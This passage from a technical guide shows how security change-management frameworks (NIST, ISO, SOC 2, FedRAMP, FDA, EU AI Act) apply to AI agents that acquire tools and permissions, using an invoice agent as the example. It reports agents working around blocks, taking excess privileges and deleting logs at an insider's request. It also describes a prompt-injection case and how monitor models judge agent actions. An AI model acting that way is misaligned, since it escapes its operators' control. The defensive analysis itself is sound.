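CM-3 explicitly covers unscheduled and unauthorised changes, so an agent's changes to itself fall within it. But its strongest enhancement, CM-3(1), depends on changes being proposed first. It requires an automated system that records proposed changes, notifies the people who can approve them, flags overdue requests and blocks each change until it is approved. This works well if an agent requests a new tool, but if it writes a helper function instead, it submits no request for the system to hold.

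CM-3 also lets the organisation decide which types of change to control. The organisation can exempt an agent's temporary scripts, for example, but nobody will review the types of change it exempts.

For changes that do go to review, CM-4 requires people with the right skills to analyze their effects. They look at design documents and consider whether the change creates new risks. If the invoice agent requested an email tool, a reviewer could easily miss the main risk, which comes from the agent's existing access to suppliers' bank details. The tool might be the one the rest of the company uses, with a good security record, so an analysis of the tool alone would find little wrong. The reviewer should therefore start with the manifest as it would look after the change.

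CM-4(2) requires another check after the change to confirm that the affected safeguards still work. This is valuable for agents because a new tool can bypass a safeguard without altering it. For example, an earlier version of the agent may have had to send every message through accounts staff, and the email tool would let it send messages directly.

CM-2(6) helps with agents that revise their own skills. It requires a separate baseline for development and testing, where NIST expects organisations to need more flexibility than in live operation. The agent can then revise skills freely in the test environment, but each new version must be proposed as a change before it reaches the live agent.

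Temporary sub-agents are hard to track in the inventory that CM-8 requires. NIST recognises a similar difficulty with virtual machines, which are invisible to the network when not in use, and accepts an inventory that is as complete as is reasonable. But virtual machines are usually used again, while a sub-agent may exist for a minute and never return. CA-9, which covers connections inside a system, lets an organisation authorise a class of similar components, such as printers with specified capabilities, instead of each individual connection. An organisation could handle temporary sub-agents the same way, by approving one class with fixed tools, fixed permissions and a maximum lifetime.

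CM-14 requires a digital signature, which shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. But a remote tool has no file to install, and code an agent has just written has no publisher to sign it. The organisation can instead sign its own saved copies of tool definitions and skills, and configure the agent's software to load only those. The signature then shows that the organisation approved the item, as long as the agent cannot use the signing key.

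### When the agent makes the change

CM-5 requires an organisation to define, document, approve and enforce restrictions on access for making changes. In its discussion of the control, NIST explains that only "qualified and authorized individuals" should have this access. If an agent's account can write to the folder from which the agent loads its skills, the organisation could document and approve this access and enforce it through file permissions. It could also log every edit, as CM-5(1) requires. It would then have a good case that it complies with CM-5, although the agent could still rewrite its own skills at any time.

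CM-5 fails in this case because it restricts which accounts can change a system on the assumption that the people using those accounts are separate from the system. An agent's account belongs to the system itself. Excluding that account solves the problem, but the control's wording does not require the organisation to do so.

CM-5(4) adds dual authorisation for selected components, requiring two qualified people to approve and implement a change. NIST recommends that organisations consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Two agents would be a poor replacement for these people because the organisation cannot hold either agent accountable, and if both use the same model and read the same misleading document, they may well make the same mistake. Rotating the duty to another copy of that model would not add new judgement.

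AC-5, which requires separation of duties, has the same weakness. It is meant to prevent any one person from controlling every step of a sensitive process, but a single agent may request a change, assess it and carry it out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners adapt the principle to agents by giving them separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries. They also recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones.

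Separating roles is sound because permissions can enforce it. A Reader without write access cannot make a change, whatever it outputs. Approval by several agents is less convincing, and the guidance doesn't specify how much their models or information must differ. It would be safer to let agents flag problems but have a person or a fixed rule approve the change.

The six agencies also recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges or delegating without approval, unless there is an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The recommendation is ambiguous because the exception could apply only to delegation or also to privilege changes. If it applies to both, an agent could increase its own privileges as long as it set an expiry time and recorded the grant. An organisation should adopt the stricter reading and ban agents from changing their own privileges.

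The separation of responsibilities in CM-9(1) works for agents without adaptation. It gives responsibility for developing the configuration management process to people who are not directly involved in developing the system. A team that has built an agent usually wants it to do more, so someone else should decide which changes need review.

AC-6, least privilege, is easier to adapt than AC-5. In draft guidance on AI systems, NIST (2026) applies it to "non-human identities" and gives AI agents as an example. NIST suggests separate identities for different services and expects the access they need to change over time. An agent's access needs even more frequent adjustment, because nobody knows exactly which steps the agent will take. If the organisation grants everything the agent might need, the agent has too much access for most tasks. The six agencies recommend that organisations issue credentials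 that expire when a job is complete, grant extra rights for sub-tasks, and withdraw those rights as soon as each sub-task finishes.

### Logs and recovery

Protecting logs under AU-9 is straightforward if the people being logged have no reason to touch them. A maintenance agent, however, may have good reasons for broad access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

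Recovery under CP-10 depends on having a known state to return to, which CM-2(3) supports by requiring the organisation to keep a set number of earlier baselines. Under NIST's requirements for contingency plans, a full restoration should also not weaken the original controls. Restoring only an agent's program could weaken them, because the old program might start with the new permissions or with an instruction in memory to skip a check. A complete restoration would still not recall an email that the agent had sent.

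### Counterparts in ISO standards and SOC 2

Companies outside the US government often use other frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 27001:2022, an international standard for managing information security that companies can be certified against. Three controls in its Annex A cover similar subjects to NIST's. Control 8.9 covers configuration management, like CM-2 and NIST's control for security settings, CM-6. Control 8.19 covers installing software on operational systems and is closest to CM-11. Control 8.32 covers change management, like CM-3.

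In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor assesses a service provider's controls. Criterion CC8.1 covers how the provider authorises, tests and approves changes. An auditor commonly samples the provider's list of changes and asks for evidence that someone approved each one. If an agent's changes to itself never appear on the list, the auditor cannot select them, and the provider could pass the test without controlling those changes. A provider that uses such agents should therefore add any differences it finds in its drift comparisons to the list.

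ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities and risk assessment more than the settings of a particular agent, so it complements the other standards but does not replace them. These frameworks match only by subject, so evidence that satisfies one may not satisfy another, and a company seeking certification must work from the full text of the standard.

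### The Five Eyes guidance

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies is the clearest official statement on whether existing frameworks suit agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May 2026. The six agencies represent all the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

The agencies favour existing frameworks because these let organisations apply proven principles, such as layered defences and access management, to both AI and other IT. They warn in one sentence that mechanisms made for people do not always carry over to agents, but they do not list those mechanisms. Their recommendations suggest some examples. One is that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. A change process for employees rarely needs such a rule, because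 it usually relies on them to recognise when they should ask.

The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. The invoice agent's task might not qualify even before the agent requests an email tool, because it involves reading suppliers' bank details. A company could argue that read-only access keeps the risk low, but would find it harder to argue that the task is not sensitive.

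The guidance contains well over a hundred recommendations but does not rank them, and it offers little evidence of how well each one works. It also does not link them to SP 800-53 control numbers, so a security team has to do that itself. Some recommendations are demanding, such as requiring a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. A small organisation would probably do better to start with the ban on agents changing their own privileges and the approved list of tools, since both directly limit how far an agent can expand its scope.

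### The case for rules specific to agents

In March 2026, companies, trade associations and researchers sent NIST more than 80 substantive comments on how to secure agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises them for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Supporters of this position included Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

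But the comments also treated agents as fundamentally different from ordinary software and chatbots, usually because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many steps taken at machine speed. Boston Consulting Group argued that security now depends more on what a system is permitted to do than on what a model can generate.

These positions are compatible, because most respondents wanted the existing frameworks to include rules for agents. Their most frequent requests included an agent-specific supplement to NIST's guidance, verifiable identities for agents, monitoring with rollback, and human oversight that increases with the stakes. Some, including Anthropic and Microsoft, also wanted new definitions of a security incident.

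Respondents also often asked for a layer of fixed rules outside the model. Several argued that safeguards within the model are not enough, and two cited attacks that adapt to such defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. That figure comes from deliberate attacks, so it does not show how often an agent would exceed its scope in normal work, but it is a good reason not to count the model's refusal as one of the controls in the table. CM-5, for instance, would offer little protection if the only barrier were an instruction to the agent not to edit its skills.

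Many respondents sell the products they recommended, so the number of comments in favour of a measure is weak evidence that it works. Okta, for example, sells identity management and asked NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". That recommendation may still be right. Wallsten and Oh Lam see agent identity as the clearest example of a risk in the standards process. Competitors would have to build around whichever design NIST chose, and the company behind that design could gain a lasting advantage.

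Trade associations generally wanted any guidance to be voluntary. ACT, which represents app developers, added that NIST should not assume every company has the resources of a large cloud provider, because that could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam take this concern seriously but do not consider it a major problem for now, because the respondents work on many parts of agent systems and no one company's preferences would define the framework. They also doubt that voluntary guidance would stay optional in practice, since courts may use a NIST standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require it. Companies that run agents therefore have a reason to follow NIST's work even if no law requires it.

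### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is already developing the kind of supplement that most respondents requested, in the form of control overlays, which adapt a general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls from SP 800-53, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. The project covers five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents working together. NIST describes these agents as able to plan, adapt and act with limited human supervision, but its short descriptions do not mention agents that acquire new tools or permissions.

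NIST's series of AI overlays is behind schedule. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and originally aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast outcomes such as equipment failures. The outline moved the target for the first drafts to the quarter that ended in June and listed the agent overlay, NISTIR 8605D, last among the planned publications. NIST expected to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed.

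On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project COSIS to comply with an executive order on terminology. The project's current page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still lists both agent use cases, but the only overlay material it offers for download is the January outline for predictive AI.

That outline is a limited guide to what the agent overlay will contain. Of the twelve controls in the table, it includes sample text for AC-6, CM-2 and CM-4, and proposes CM-3 and CM-5 without text. It does not mention CM-11, the control that fits agents best. The omission is understandable because a system that predicts equipment failures does not usually install its own tools, and NIST states that the list is incomplete. NIST also assumes in the outline that the organisation already uses its standard controls for moderate-impact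 systems, where a failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. An agent that can make large payments may need stronger protection.

The outline has sample text for eleven controls, and none of it changes a control's requirement. For ten, it changes only the discussion, and for the other it also fills in a blank. If NIST treats agents the same way, its overlay could explain in the discussion of CM-5 that an agent should not change itself, but the requirement would still allow it to. NIST has invited suggestions for new controls, so it could still adopt a firmer rule.

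The overlays will be voluntary, and an organisation can write its own in the meantime. For CM-5, it could bar any account an agent can use from changing that agent's tools, permissions, instructions or safeguards. For CM-11, it could define "user" to include agents and name the collection from which they may install tools. For CM-3(5), it could require that an agent be suspended if any of its live tools is not in the manifest. If the organisation keeps these additions in one document that covers all its agents, it will only need to revise that document when NIST publishes its own version.

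## Sorting changes by risk and approving some in advance

An organisation whose staff reviewed every change to its agents would soon run out of reviewers. If 40 agents each request five changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take more than 33 hours of work a day. According to the Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, heavy approval processes slow routine work, and people bypass them in emergencies.

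Sorting changes by risk lets reviewers concentrate on the changes that need judgement. The organisation can approve the lowest-risk kinds of change in advance, within stated limits, so that each instance needs no new decision. These pre-authorised changes work like ITIL's standard changes, except that the people who write a standard procedure normally know what the change will be. With an agent, the organisation has to decide how much it can approve before it knows what the agent will change.

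### Four questions about a proposed change

A change's risk class depends on whether the organisation can reverse its effects, which data and systems it reaches, whether it gives the agent new authority or only makes its existing tasks more convenient, and whether any component it adds comes from a verified source.

A change's reversibility depends on whether the actions it makes possible can be undone, not on whether the change itself can be. An administrator can remove an email tool in seconds, but cannot recall the emails the agent has already sent. Some actions are harder to reverse than they look. The assistant that took a gym customer off a waiting list, for example, could not put the customer back. Disclosure is never fully reversible, because people who have read a supplier's bank details still know them after the agent loses access.

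The organisation judges a change's reach by comparing the data classes, accounts and network destinations in the manifest with those the agent could access after the change. It should count everything the agent could then do, including through its existing tools.

A change adds only convenience if the agent could already get the same result, more slowly, with its approved tools. For example, a new tool might fetch fifty invoices in one call instead of making fifty separate calls. A change adds authority if it allows a result that the agent was not previously permitted to produce. Greater speed can blur this distinction because an agent that can copy the whole supplier database in a minute is more dangerous than one that would need a month. A change that adds only convenience should therefore keep the existing limits on volume.

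A source is verified if the organisation knows who published the component and has checked that it matches a version somebody examined. A component's popularity is not enough to verify its source. A function that the agent wrote and saved is unverified until somebody examines and signs it.

### A rule for three classes

A change is pre-authorised only if it passes all four questions. It is restricted if it allows an irreversible action, weakens a safeguard or brings in an unverified component. Every other change is reviewed. If nobody can answer a question, the organisation should assume the riskier answer.

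| Class | Conditions | Who decides | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorised | Reversible effects, no new data or systems, no added authority, verified source | A fixed rule, after automated tests | A signed update to read_invoice that corrects an error and returns the same fields |
| Reviewed | New reach or authority, but reversible effects and a verified source | One person who did not request or build the change | A tool that reads records of returned goods |
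| Restricted | Irreversible effects, a weaker safeguard or an unverified source | The agent's owner and a security specialist together | An email tool |

The automated tests matter even for a signed update, because a supplier's well-meant change can make an agent worse at its job.

A similar rule works for individual actions, letting an agent take reversible ones without approval but not irreversible ones. The rule can apply differently to uses of the same tool, so an agent could save draft emails without asking but wait for a person's approval before sending them. This is a sensible default, but reversibility is only a rough guide to harm. Sending a supplier an automatic receipt is usually trivial, even though it can't be undone. If an agent suspends 5,000 supplier accounts, the suppliers may go unpaid until someone reverses the suspension.

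Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a model that weighs harm against the cost of review. Let *a* be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the basic expected harm from an unreviewed one. Errors can also spread through later actions that nobody checks, and *β* measures how strongly they do so. The expected cost per action is then

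*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

If the harm per action, *h*, is below the cost of a review, *c*, the cost is lowest when the agent takes a share *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*) of its actions without review, up to a maximum of 1. If *β* is 1.5, that share is about 78% when the harm is 30% of the review cost and about 8% when it is 80%. At this *β*, review stops being worthwhile only when the harm is 25% of the review cost or less. Once the harm equals or exceeds the review cost, a person should review everything. An agent whose errors spread may therefore need some review even if the harm per action is below the cost of a review.

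Darapaneni and colleagues recommend setting autonomy separately for each class of action, and they exclude some actions from the calculation because the law requires human involvement. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured *h* or *β* in a working deployment. The model can help decide whether a class needs more or less review, but its percentages are only illustrative. It also relies on average harm, which can make a rare but ruinous action look acceptable.

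### How AWS sorts the same changes

AWS also recommends three tiers. Changes to logging settings, minor changes to prompt wording and similar edits that cannot materially alter the agent's behaviour are low risk and need only automated validation. New tool integrations, structural changes to prompts and adjustments to model parameters are medium risk and also need peer review. Greater autonomy, new categories of tool and changes to the model or its guardrails are high risk and need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

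The two schemes agree on most changes, but logging is an exception. Changing a log setting may leave an agent's behaviour unchanged while removing the evidence of what it did. The invoice agent's manifest lists a log of every tool call as a required safeguard, so switching that log off is a restricted change under the four-question rule.

The email tool could fall into either of AWS's upper tiers, because it is both a new tool integration and, for this agent, a new category of tool. A team in a hurry might prefer to call it a new integration. The team would have less room to choose if the tier depended on whether anyone can reverse the tool's effects.

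AWS also suggests that if an approver does not respond, low-risk changes should be approved automatically and higher-risk ones sent to a backup approver. Automatic approval is reasonable for a change that adds no authority. For any other change, no response should count as refusal, particularly if an agent can submit requests outside working hours.

Technical tiers can also miss changes in how an agent's work affects the business. A second page of the guidance, AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, recommends also classifying each change by business impact, from none to an effect on legal compliance. It also recommends checking periodically, for example every quarter, that each agent still fits current business processes. A change in company policy may require a new decision about an agent that has not itself changed.

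### Changes that are harmless one at a time

The invoice agent has six tools that read private records, none of which can send anything outside the company. An email tool can send messages out, but it cannot read those records. A reviewer who examined the seven tools one by one could reasonably approve each, but combining them creates six new routes by which data can leave the company. The agent can now email out what it reads about invoices, orders, deliveries, suppliers or payments, or the results of its invoice searches.

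An agent with *r* tools that read private data and *s* tools that send information out has *r* × *s* routes by which private data can leave. Adding a sending tool creates *r* new routes, and adding a tool that reads private data creates *s*. An email tool therefore creates no new routes on an agent that reads only public web pages.

Two pending requests can together create a route that neither reviewer counts. Suppose one team wants to give the invoice agent a seventh reader and another wants to add the email tool. Under the current manifest, the reader would add no routes and the email tool would add six, but approving both would add seven. Reviewers should therefore recalculate the total after every approval or consider pending requests together.

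The count is quick to calculate, but it treats every route as equally serious, even though emailing a supplier's bank details is worse than emailing a delivery date. It also doesn't account for emails that combine records from several of the six readers. There are 63 different selections of readers an email could draw on, and some would reveal more than their parts. However, the count overstates the danger if the email tool can write only to the company's own accounts staff.

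Some routes do not fit the formula. A web browser can send data as well as read it, because an agent can put private data into the address of a page it requests. The invoice agent already sends records to its model supplier, but the count leaves this out because the model is not a tool. An agent with no sending tool could save a file in a shared folder, and another agent could then email it. To find this kind of route, the organisation has to trace how data could flow across all its agents.

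Interactions between systems can cause harm without any leak. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates the risk of surgery, and others use its score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarms for patients on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, so a reviewer looking only at that system would see an improvement. But the update also changes what the scores mean. The dosing and alarm systems then receive scores unlike those used to validate them, so they may perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

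### Medical devices: naming the changes beforehand

Medical device regulation is the strictest of three regulatory models for approving changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before manufacturers can sell them. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI-enabled device can include a plan for later changes in its application. The plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The manufacturer can then update the software without a new marketing application for each covered change, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

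The company with the invoice agent could write a similar plan for updates to read_invoice. The plan could describe the modification as a new version from the same publisher that returns the same fields. The method could be to run the new version on 200 past invoices and reject it if the agent misses any mismatch it found before. The impact assessment would cover the effect on the agent's other five tools.

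An open-ended agent could not supply such a plan for tools it has not yet chosen. Its owner could write "any tool that helps to resolve a mismatch", but nobody can assess the impact of an unknown tool, because the impact depends on both the tool and what the agent can already do. Advance approval works well for foreseeable updates to known parts, which probably account for many of an agent's changes but few of the most dangerous ones.

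### Government cloud services: notice instead of permission

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) announced that cloud providers would no longer have to ask the government for permission to improve their own services and could notify their government customers instead. FedRAMP does not ask for a list of future changes.

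The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), divide significant changes into three classes:

| Class | Typical change | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular patches and maintenance | None |
| Adaptive | Larger improvements that need some planning and checking | Within 10 business days of finishing |
| Transformative | Rare changes that alter the service's risk profile | At least 30 and again 10 business days before starting; within 5 business days of finishing, and again within 5 of verifying |

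A change that would move the whole service to another certification class needs a new assessment. Providers have been able to use these rules since 4 July 2026, and those that already hold a certification must follow them from 1 January 2027, with grace periods.

In the programme's examples, adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it does not expose federal customers' data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects those data differently from existing services is transformative. By analogy, a new version of the invoice agent's model might be adaptive, while the email tool would be transformative because it lets the agent do something new with private records.

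The provider must have a reliable process beforehand for evaluating every potential significant change and keeping auditable records of the evaluation. Each notice must include the reason for the change, an impact analysis, and the name and title of the person who approved it. An agent could fill in most of the notice, but it could not be the approver. It would also struggle to use the routine class, because FedRAMP reserves that class for things the provider does regularly, and a tool the agent has just discovered is new.

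Some of the routine examples, such as updating firewall rules and generating access tokens, would be risky for an agent. They are normal maintenance for a provider's staff but would give an agent new network reach or new credentials. Notice after the event is also too slow for changes made within a task, since an agent could use a new tool thousands of times in ten business days. However, FedRAMP can require advance approval again as a condition of a corrective action plan, and this is well worth copying. An organisation could withdraw an agent's pre-authorised changes after a breach and review every change until it has fixed the cause.

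### EU law: substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

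The same paragraph makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A system that gets better at ranking applicants fits that description. An agent that gains an email tool probably does not, because it has acquired a new function.

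A provider might still plan for a particular tool in the initial assessment, because Article 3(23) excludes foreseen changes whether or not the system learns. It would need to specify the tool well enough to show that the system would still comply. It could do this for a named email tool with fixed recipients, but hardly for "whatever tools the agent finds useful". CERRE lists added tools and agent software among the changes that can alter a system's risks. It sees a more basic problem in that general-purpose agents often have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose against which to judge a change.

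As CERRE explains, the EU's general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product skip repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect. This is risky for agents. If the invoice agent gained an email tool, its six readers would all appear unaffected because their code stays the same, but the tool changes where their data can go.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The Omnibus also amended Article 43. The European Commission notes that the text on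 its website does not yet include the amendments, so providers need the official version to see the current wording.

High-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Slaughter and May report that the cut-off for this exemption is still 2 August 2026, even though the duties start later. A provider that relies on the exemption could lose it if its agent gains a major new tool. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, but its owner can still judge each change against an assessed purpose.

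### Whether useful limits are too wide

People often call the limits of an advance approval its envelope. All three models leave some choice about how wide to make it, and CERRE observes that providers of high-risk systems can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. The main objection to pre-authorising an agent's changes is that a narrow envelope covers little beyond routine updates, so the agent still has to wait whenever it needs something new, but an envelope wide enough to avoid the wait also covers things nobody foresaw. Even 20 approved tools have more than a million possible combinations, too many for any reviewer to examine.

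The objection is strong against an envelope that consists of a list of tools, but weaker against one that limits what the agent may be able to do after any change. For example, the company could pre-authorise any signed, read-only tool that returns data the invoice agent may already read, provided the agent has no tool that sends information out. Without a sending tool, there can be no route from a reading tool to a sending tool, whichever reading tools the agent adds. A program can check this condition every time, so the company does not have to foresee each tool.

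Such conditions prevent only the harms that somebody thought to write down. For example, they would not stop the invoice agent from identifying suppliers that tolerate late payment. The conditions also depend on correct labels, since a tool marked read-only may still send data.

An expiry date limits how long a mistake in the envelope can last. If the agent receives a tool for one task and loses it half an hour later, no attacker can exploit that access the following week. But an agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour, so expiry cannot make an irreversible action safe. Expiry also achieves little if approvals renew automatically and nobody reviews how the agent used them.

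Staged autonomy lets an organisation gather evidence before it expands what an agent may do. GovTech took this approach when it introduced coding assistants in phases. An agent might begin by drafting emails that a person checks and sends. If 300 drafts in a row contain no serious error, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 1%, because a higher rate would produce 300 drafts without one less than 5% of the time. It could then let the agent send one kind of message to recipients on a fixed list. Each stage should begin only when a rule is met, based on records that the agent cannot edit.

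This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that later work resembles the test, but both assumptions can fail for agents. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a procurement agent reads a supplier's catalogue page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A long record of good orders would not have predicted this, and each order could have been within the agent's spending limit. A cap of ten orders between reviews would have cut the loss by three quarters, so an envelope should limit totals as well as single actions.

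Small approved changes can also add up. CERRE suggests that the EU could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to providers' compliance costs. The check is much cheaper for an organisation that keeps every version of its manifests and can compare the current version with the last one a person reviewed in full. If the invoice agent has gained five readers since then, the owner should reconsider the whole agent, even if every addition met the conditions.

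With narrow limits, expiry and staged autonomy, an organisation can therefore answer the objection for changes whose worst effects it can describe and reverse. The invoice company could safely pre-authorise signed updates and, for single tasks, extra readers of data that the agent is already allowed to see. It could not safely pre-authorise the agent's first email tool, because that tool would break the condition that makes the extra readers safe.

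## Approval gates for new tools, permissions and code

An approval gate is a point where a change or action waits until a person or a fixed rule allows it. Any change the organisation has not authorised in advance must pass through one, including the invoice agent's first email tool. The system refuses the agent's attempt and creates an approval request from it. Staff then gather evidence and test the tool in isolation before someone other than the agent decides. If that person approves, the agent receives a narrow grant with an expiry date.

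### Turning a refusal into a request

Suppose the invoice agent finds that a supplier has charged for 120 boxes when only 100 arrived. It discovers an email tool on one of the company's servers and tries to use it to question the charge.

The control system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe blocks any action the organisation has not defined. It also records the attempt, so an operator can see what the agent tried to do and decide whether to define the action. Once the action is defined, the organisation can write rules for its use. The organisation therefore doesn't have to predict everything its agents might need.

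The system keeps one row for each type of action and updates it after every attempt. A person usually stops after an error message, but an agent may retry so often that separate rows would fill the table. The row contains the names of the inputs, such as recipient, subject and body, but never their contents, because nobody has yet decided whether that data is safe to keep. If the system fails to record an attempt, it still refuses the action. Oswal and Cadeddu have not published measured results from their pilots.

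A refused attempt shows what the agent tried to do but not whether the company needs it, so it is not enough to justify a request. Even repeated attempts are weak evidence of need, since the agent may be stuck in a loop or following an instruction hidden in an invoice. The agent's owner should confirm the need before a request goes to reviewers, so that they do not waste time on unnecessary ones.

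The agent may also look for a way around the refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes examples from the company's internal incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. After a login error, one agent searched through configuration files for other credentials. Another retried a failed software release with an option that skipped the safety check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website.

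In auto mode, a separate AI model reviews Claude Code's riskier actions in place of the user. When this model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the block. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, the system passes control to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available. An organisation could apply similar limits when an agent's requests for tools or permissions are repeatedly refused.

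### Evidence the agent did not write

The request should give the tool's name, version, source and hash, the instruction a person originally gave the agent, and the manifest as it would look after the change. For the email tool, the new manifest would show the six routes by which private records could leave the company. As with drift comparisons, programs should collect this information directly from the systems that hold it.

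An agent may write a persuasive case for its own request, for example by claiming that the supplier has agreed to receive automated queries. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its reviewing model reads, so that the agent cannot talk the model into a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages and the results of tool calls, the model performed worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A version that read only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore shows the model the user's messages and the tool calls.

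Anthropic tested this on a model, so the result may not apply to human reviewers. Showing reviewers the original instruction and the attempted action before the agent's explanation would still be sensible. The explanation can help them understand the task, but somebody should check each factual claim in it.

Reviewers also need to treat a tool's own description with caution. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an agent's preference for one email tool over another is weak evidence of its quality. The agencies recommend writing descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

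### Testing in isolation

The agencies also recommend testing agents in a sandbox, a closed environment separate from live systems. The company could give a copy of the invoice agent the email tool, a dummy mail server and 200 past invoices with invented bank details. Testers would check who receives each message and whether it contains anything it should not. They should also hide an instruction in one invoice, such as a request to send the full supplier list to an outside address, to see whether the agent follows it. Testing the email tool without the agent would not show this.

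Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandbox with outside network access can still leak data, and that the agent's prompts and files still go to the model's supplier. Testing with invented records solves most of this problem. If the tool runs on its publisher's server, testers can allow connections to that server and block all others.

An agent or tool that passes sandbox tests may still misbehave in a live system. The six agencies caution that agents may act differently during evaluation, and a malicious tool could behave well until it is deployed. Testing is best at finding ordinary faults, such as a tool copying every message to its publisher.

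When an agent asks to keep code, the reviewer should read the code and not just the command that runs it. For example, if an agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, Claude Code's reviewing model evaluates the contents of the script. The reviewer should also check whether the code downloads other software when it runs. If it does, its behaviour can change while its hash stays the same, so the organisation should pin the version of every package the code uses and block further downloads.

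### Who may decide

Under the Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent may not decide when it needs approval or change its own privileges. An organisation doesn't meet this standard if its only approval rule is a line in the agent's prompt. If the invoice agent were told to "ask before using a new tool", it would still decide whether a tool counts as new. The agencies also warn that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives. The instruction may prevent some pointless attempts, but the gate has to work even if the agent ignores the instruction.

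Because the email tool is a restricted change, the head of accounts payable and a security specialist must both approve it. Neither approver should be someone who built the tool. The accounts clerk whose work has stopped can explain why the agent needs it, but should not approve it, because the clerk has a strong reason to say yes.

Delegation can make a request look as though a person authorised it. When Claude Code creates a helper agent, the helper receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally appear. A check inside the helper would therefore treat the whole task as something the user wanted. Anthropic instead checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while it is still clear that the agent chose the task. An approval gate should likewise trace each request back to a person's instruction.

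A user's genuine instruction may not authorise what the agent requests. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewing model had allowed and found that the model had usually identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, a manager who tells the invoice agent to "sort this out with the supplier" has not approved giving it an email tool. The approval should name the tool, the permission and the limits.

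### A narrow grant for the exact version

Agents may request much more access than a task requires. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked Claude Code to set up read-only billing access, it selected a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. A reviewing model caught the mismatch. Human reviewers should also compare the request with the task, and they should write the terms of the grant themselves.

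For the invoice agent, they could approve the following:

| Field | Terms of the grant |
|---|---|
| Tool | send_email 1.0, with hashes of its definition and package |
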